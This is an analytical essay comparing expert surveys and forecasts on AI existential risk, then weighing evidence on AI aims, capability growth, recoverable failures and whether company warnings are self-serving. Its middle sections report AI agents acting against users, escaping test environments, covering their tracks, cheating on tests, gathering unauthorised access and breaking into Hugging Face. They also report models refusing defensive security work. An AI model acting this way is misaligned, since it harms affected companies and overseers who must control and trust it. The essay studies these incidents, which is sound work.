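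Leaders of organisations that work on existential risk are also a selected group. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit of such leaders estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, and allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Somebody who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to make a career of reducing it, so the 25% can't represent experts in general. But these people have probably thought about the question for longer than most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and a survey that left them out would also be biased.

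Even in this group, a high estimate did not always reflect a belief that machines will escape control. On average, the 59 respondents slightly favoured devoting less of their community's effort to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 wanted more effort devoted to preventing people from using AI to seize power. They also disagreed about what "disempowerment" includes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

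### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts about their reasons for thinking control will succeed or fail, which an estimate of the probability of extinction doesn't show. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

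Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These clusters roughly match LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions.

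| Statement | All who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
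| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions differ most about whether an AI could be switched off and whether warnings are overstated. They hardly differ about whether an AI would have self-preservation drives, which half of all respondents expect. A researcher can evidently expect an AI to resist being switched off without expecting it to succeed.

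The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. Some links were stronger, but at 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people must hold a mixture of views. If 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must agree with both, because the shares add up to 120%. Those people may think that the loudest warnings go too far but the problem still deserves work.

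The column for safety researchers needs the most caution. Every average in it is a whole number divided by seven, so it almost certainly describes seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study, so most of these seven probably did too. Their answers can't show what safety researchers think in general, and if one of them changed an answer from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by more than half a point. The averages in the industry column are consistent with 14 people.

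Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew less tended to worry less. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about a quarter of the sample was familiar with the term, so the 15% is perhaps four people.

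Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Learning about the research may make people more worried, but people who are already worried about AI also have more reason to read about ideas such as instrumental convergence than people who consider the subject silly. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't separate these explanations, and a short reading exercise included in it barely changed anyone's views.

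### What comes to mind first

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand, as she describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs, 5.1% hype, 4.0% the alignment and control of AI, and 3.4% existential risk.

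More of these researchers named exaggerated claims about AI than named extinction. Some of those who named exaggerated claims had warnings of catastrophe in mind, such as the one who complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype about existential risk, and concludes that most researchers worry about how people use AI today. She adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

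How much larger the share is depends on how the answers were sorted. The answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" was placed under a general safety heading, not under alignment or existential risk. Separate headings for advanced AI and human disempowerment held another 2.0% and 1.0%. All five headings add up to 12%, or roughly one researcher in eight. The true share with worries of this kind is probably lower, because some of those answers were about other things and one answer could count under several headings (the shares for all the headings add up to about 137%).

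The sample has problems too. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey, and says the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She may favor her own survey over a rival's, but a response rate that low could substantially bias the results in either direction.

A more serious mistake is to read the 3% as the share of researchers who think existential risk is real. UCL's survey asked an open question about the biggest worry, which produces low numbers for almost every risk. Only 8.8% of respondents named misinformation, for example, but when AI Impacts asked researchers directly, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The gap for extinction is proportionally about as large. Only 3.4% named it in the open question, but between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance when asked directly.

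The open-ended question still measures which problems feel pressing to researchers, which a probability estimate doesn't. A respondent could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about jobs. It is fair to cite UCL's result against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but not against the claim that many of them think it could happen.

### How bad counts as a catastrophe

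The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, avoids some of these problems by defining its outcomes and asking about different speeds of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. The survey also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions.

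In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

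| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

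How much the 10% matters therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is, and the panel's forecast was easy to misread. In 2025 the institute asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow panellists would pick each scenario in 2030 as closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. These figures are not the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, because an expert who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported such figures as plain probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected.

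If the shares are used as probabilities anyway, and the risk with moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. The two surveys count different events, so the closeness of this range to AI Impacts' 5% doesn't show that they agree. The institute's survey would count a plague that killed a fifth of humanity, which AI Impacts' would not, but it would leave out a takeover that killed no one and left people permanently powerless. AI Impacts' survey would include that outcome, which Aguirre and others who worry about control fear most.

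The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, the group with the best forecasting records, gave this a median probability of 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. But studies of long-range forecasting have often found that superforecasters give much lower probabilities than experts to the most extreme outcomes, such as extinction.

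A low threshold also helps explain the most alarming recent headline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no new measures.

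A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is not very high. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, whether or not AI was involved. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

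The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave about a 17% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030, falling to 9% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by the same year, even with rapid progress. The panel's higher threshold for a catastrophe, 10% of humanity or more than 800 million people, probably explains most of this difference. Saeri and colleagues also report means instead of medians, and they let experts nominate themselves and rate only the risks they specialised in. They acknowledge that experts recruited this way may be more concerned than others. About 20% of the experts whose invitations they could track completed the survey, and 214 of the 272 finished all three rounds.

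The survey's most useful result may be the comparison between the two scenarios, since the same experts used the same definitions for both. They expected ordinary precautions to roughly halve the risk from misalignment, which fits the view that control is difficult but not hopeless. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

### One researcher in two headlines

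Suppose Maya, a researcher who builds medical software, takes part in several of these surveys. She thinks there is a 12% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with most of that risk coming after 2060. She is also nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election.

When a UCL survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. A researcher might have answered "fake videos before elections" because she often argues about them with her brother. The UCL team would have filed her answer under misinformation and counted her among the other 97%, even if she also worried about existential risk.

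When AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, she answers 12%. This counts her in the headline finding that up to half of researchers see at least a 10% chance. Her answer is consistent with her earlier one, because the first question asked her to rank her worries and the second asked her to estimate the probability of one of them.

Her other answers could also support either side. She tells Field that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but also that these risks are generally overstated, because she has just heard Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asks how likely it is that 10% of humanity will die, she says 4%, because most of her 12% estimate is for a future in which people lose power without dying.

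People like Maya could easily be common enough to produce both headlines. If 45 of every 100 researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and three or four would name existential risk as their greatest worry, only about one in thirteen of the first group needs to rank it first. For misinformation, the ratio is about one in ten.

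## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence says

Surveys can show how many experts expect people to keep control of AI, but not at which step of the argument experts begin to disagree. Researchers have looked for that step in two projects. In one, they used language models to break down interviews with prominent people in the field. In the other, they put 22 forecasters with opposing views in touch with each other for eight weeks.

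### Nine thousand pairs of arguments

Koçak and colleagues collected what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the risks and effects of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the results and wrote the final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker's argument needed but the speaker never stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

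The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the 40 in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory, then searched for the premises that clashed. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain even after another was settled.

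| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Countermeasures have always followed new technology | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |

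Definitions make up the small remainder. The last two columns show that forecasts accounted for more than twice as large a share of the clashes as of the premises speakers used, and facts for about half as large a share.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and mostly agree about what AI can do now. The models found seven disagreements between them, including three root disagreements. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so engineers can add guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves and encountering malicious people. LeCun also thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones, and that countermeasures will appear as they have for other technologies. Yampolskiy replies to both points that there is no second chance after extinction.

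The other four disagreements all depend on whether progress is gradual. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining their designs for decades, without any general theory of safety. The comparison supports his view only if AI developers get enough time to do the same.

Fridman chose the guests, so the percentages describe his podcast, not AI experts in general. Most of the pairs never spoke to each other, and some might have found that they meant the same thing if they had. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover the later stage, in which the models labeled who disagreed with whom and about what.

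Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen complained on the podcast that nobody can test predictions of AI catastrophe. This is an objection to a way of reasoning, and more research on causes might not answer it. The forecasters in the other project had the same difficulty.

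### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

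The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A takeover that left people numerous and prosperous but powerless would not count. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

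Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two groups converged so little. Their long-term forecasts were also similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad. But the median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

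The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. They preferred questions that would have an answer by 2030. A crux works best at bringing two people together when they expect different answers. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and the crux is whether testers will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

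| | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 75% | 22% | 14% | 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 14 = 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1% |
| Gap between them | | 15.6 points | 13.6 points | 19 points |

The gap between the two forecasters' estimates shrinks whether the answer is yes or no, because either answer surprises one of them. If both had given yes the same probability, and the worried forecaster's estimate had stayed higher, the gap could have shrunk after one answer only if it grew after the other.

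The real questions narrowed the gap much less than this. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair.

That question still has no clear answer, but there is now some evidence. METR's survey of the leading companies, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some of them, agents escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening, so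 the incident doesn't show that an AI system can avoid shutdown or survive on its own.

The sceptics had said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would influence their views, so these incidents should matter to them. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Neither group found near-term economic effects or most capability advances very informative, which suggests AI's recent successes in mathematics should have changed their minds less than the break-in did.

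Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Some people who used to doubt the more alarming arguments have partly changed theirs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Following peers makes sense when they have learned something new, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a whole group can react slowly to evidence, or all at once to very little of it.

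### Whether AI systems acquire aims of their own

Both sides can use the July incident as evidence about the aims of AI systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. The agents were trying to get a high score, training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating, and they rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

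On this account, the agents pursued the aim they were given, to pass the test, but in a way nobody wanted. Fortune (2026) similarly describes them as completing a task without malicious intent. Anthropic told Congress that incidents involving its own model were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", although thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from this statement.

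Some of OpenAI's other findings are harder to explain this way. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might help the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this, because access and information help with almost any goal. Agents also picked up goals from each other. One paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

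The agents showed little survival instinct. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some described "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm, as they called the group. LeCun could fairly cite this against the idea that intelligent systems naturally want to survive. But Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either. It protects itself only because its task requires it, and an agent that shares a task with others may have reason to sacrifice itself for that task.

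The incident therefore shows that training can produce agents that pursue a narrow aim by harmful means, but not that they have lasting aims of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Retraining could help to show which kind of aim an agent has. If OpenAI stops rewarding cheating and the behaviour disappears, even in unfamiliar settings, it was a fairly ordinary fault. If the behaviour returns in new forms in stronger models, or an agent keeps pursuing something across unrelated tasks without being rewarded for it, that would be good evidence that the agent has aims of its own.

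METR wants independent investigators to look for the "motives" behind the worst incidents and work out how training produced them. The investigators would need to run the models and study the training data, and they can currently do this only if a company lets them.

### How fast capability will grow

Forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly, mostly erring in one direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

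| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

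A general improvement in language models would raise all four results together, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate mistakes. Across their questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

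More recent forecasts of AI have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

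Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Claude and Alpöge's computer-checked proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd has some stake in showing that others were too cautious, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also scored his own prediction that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

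The evidence that progress will keep accelerating is weaker. Outsiders mostly can't check METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, because Anthropic withheld the key data. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI soon published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Sceptics add that the growth in spending behind recent gains may not continue.

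METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning.

If the pace of progress has doubled, it could now stay constant or keep doubling each year. At a constant pace, the next three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. If it kept doubling, they would bring 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). A second measurement in late 2027 would show which is happening, especially if several companies took part and published their data.

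Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones describes such a short timescale as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. If no such disaster has happened by May 2027, that will count only slightly against his claim, because he didn't say it was likely.

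### Faster progress and greater danger

People who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk.

Ignoring catastrophes caused by weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI).

Forecasts of capability bear mainly on the first factor, on which the groups in the 2023 project already agreed. They defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic thought it 90% likely by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives a second factor of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Medians don't combine exactly in this way,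 but this hardly affects the conclusion. A sceptic who became certain that powerful AI was coming would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Timing can still affect the second factor. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2090, people have less time to prepare, and there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. By their own reasoning, any of them who expected slow progress probably underestimated the risk. But the same fivefold increase would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.6%, still far from 20%.

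Highly capable AI may also have only small effects for a while. Todd points out that most forecasters rightly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. The small economic effects so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy adopts AI slowly. They are less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI system that escaped from a lab would not have to wait for other companies to reorganise their work.

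### Whether early failures will be recoverable

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and it was survivable. It did not affect customers' data, and OpenAI responded by locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying its most advanced training runs and strengthening its safeguards.

Hugging Face's defence also partly fits LeCun's prediction that good AI systems will hold back rogue ones. Fortune reports that the company first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. It then successfully used an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

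The weeks before the discovery were less reassuring. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The alert that exposed the whole affair didn't come until 19 July.

METR's investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI scientist who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models. His fellow investigator Ajeya Cotra is not sure there will be "another warning shot before it's too late".

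If a share q of serious failures is irrecoverable, then on average (1 − q)/q recoverable ones come first and serve as warnings. That means 99 warnings if q is one in a hundred, but only two if q is one in three. LeCun's argument implies that q stays small, because defences improve along with the systems they guard against. If Cotra is right to worry, q rises as systems become more capable, and a long run of survivable failures is weak evidence that the next one will be survivable.

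The participants in the 2023 project would also have disagreed about which failures to count in q, because the sceptics were more inclined to think that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI system.

Companies could track how long a misbehaving system runs before anyone understands what it is doing, and how long it then takes people to stop it. If both times get shorter as models get stronger, that would support LeCun's case. An incident that a company fully understood but could not end for weeks would be strong evidence against him, even if it did little damage.

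### Whether safety methods carry over

Developers can test their safety methods only on the systems they have, so they need some reason to expect the same methods to work on the next ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It also cites, as weaker evidence, experience with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial. Anthropic lists as limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

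Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. In October, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

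The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

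Jurkovic and colleagues call the risk low because current models have limited capabilities, so their assessment is very little evidence that present methods will work on more capable ones. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and better safeguards would have to replace it.

Another reason for doubt is OpenAI's finding that models cheat in more complex ways as they become more capable. The July incident mainly involved a highly capable research model and agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning. LeCun could reply that OpenAI was running these tests with reduced safeguards, and that engineers learn from failures like this one, as they did with jet engines. The failure shows that the model could defeat the controls OpenAI was using, but not that stronger controls would also have failed.

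Developers could test this more directly by choosing a safety method, forecasting how well it will work on the next model, and publishing the result either way. In a harder version, one team would deliberately train a hidden aim into the new model, and another would try to find it using only methods developed on older models. Repeated success would be evidence that the methods carry over, at least for models too weak to take control. If a method failed on the next model, that would be a strong reason not to rely on it for a superintelligence.

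## The claim that warnings serve the companies that make them

Outsiders learn most of what they know about advanced AI from the companies that sell it, and those companies also issue some of the most frightening warnings about it. Few other industries sell a product while warning that future versions might kill everyone.

Critics offer three explanations of how warnings serve AI companies. Warnings may advertise how powerful the product is. They may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Or they may let companies choose which dangers everybody talks about. People often conflate these explanations, although they predict different behaviour. A company that only wanted publicity would warn loudly and fight any law that cost it money, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture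 would ask for laws. A company that wanted to steer the debate would talk about distant catastrophes and resist rules on its current products. Each explanation needs its own test, because a critic who switches between them can make any conduct look self-serving.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The columnist Parmy Olson says most bluntly that the warnings are advertising. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) wrote in April that technology leaders had talked up the dangers of their own systems since the boom began, and that fear was "the ultimate sales pitch". She noticed that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but that by 2026 he and his peers talked more about lost jobs. The newer warning is much closer to an advertisement, since an employer who hears that AI can replace office workers may want to buy it. Olson had already reminded readers in February, in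 *AI job losses*, that the people who spread the most viral claims about AI would probably benefit most from them.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, applies the argument to warnings of extinction in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He jokes that AI capable of that can surely answer a few emails. A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, so he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

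His own research suggests that ordinary customers are not the audience for the warnings, since AI companies' television commercials seem to sell convenience. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and the chance to become an entrepreneur. Other AI commercials show people getting help with book clubs and children's fan letters.

Investors are a more likely audience. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, two months after its chief executive called for slower progress. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press described it as the biggest ever. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, but it is harder to tell whether they helped, because a company whose products sell this well can attract money without them.

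In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers called the episode a stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

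The alarm over GPT-2 was at best premature. It also brought OpenAI a lot of attention in the year Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. But OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise in February 2019, and it later gave the model away. It had admitted from the start that it wasn't sure it was making the right decision.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. Some critics suspected the real reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everybody. This time, however, outsiders could check the main claim, because they could verify whether a security flaw existed. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model on a simulated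 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and three months later OpenAI's agents broke into real companies.

Both announcements were good publicity, but outsiders could confirm the danger only in the second. Knowing that a warning is good publicity therefore helps very little in deciding whether to believe it.

A company's warnings can also be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, which makes such warnings a risky way to advertise. But a company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, because investors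 can sue if it hides a danger it knew about. Executives may have spoken up partly for that reason, which is unrelated to impressing customers.

### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

Andrew Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars before most of these companies existed. In October 2023 he gave a harsher explanation, telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were creating fear of human extinction to help lobbyists get damaging laws passed. The same week, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

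The economic argument is sound, because complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If a safety report and an outside audit cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $10 million. A large company could support such a rule for good reasons and still gain from it. Altman gave some support to the suspicion in May 2023, when he suggested to the US Senate that the most capable models should need a government licence.

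The companies' conduct since then doesn't fit one story.

| Law | Who backed it | Who opposed or resisted it | Whom its main duties cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, lukewarmly, after lawmakers amended it | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
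| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor signed it | A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

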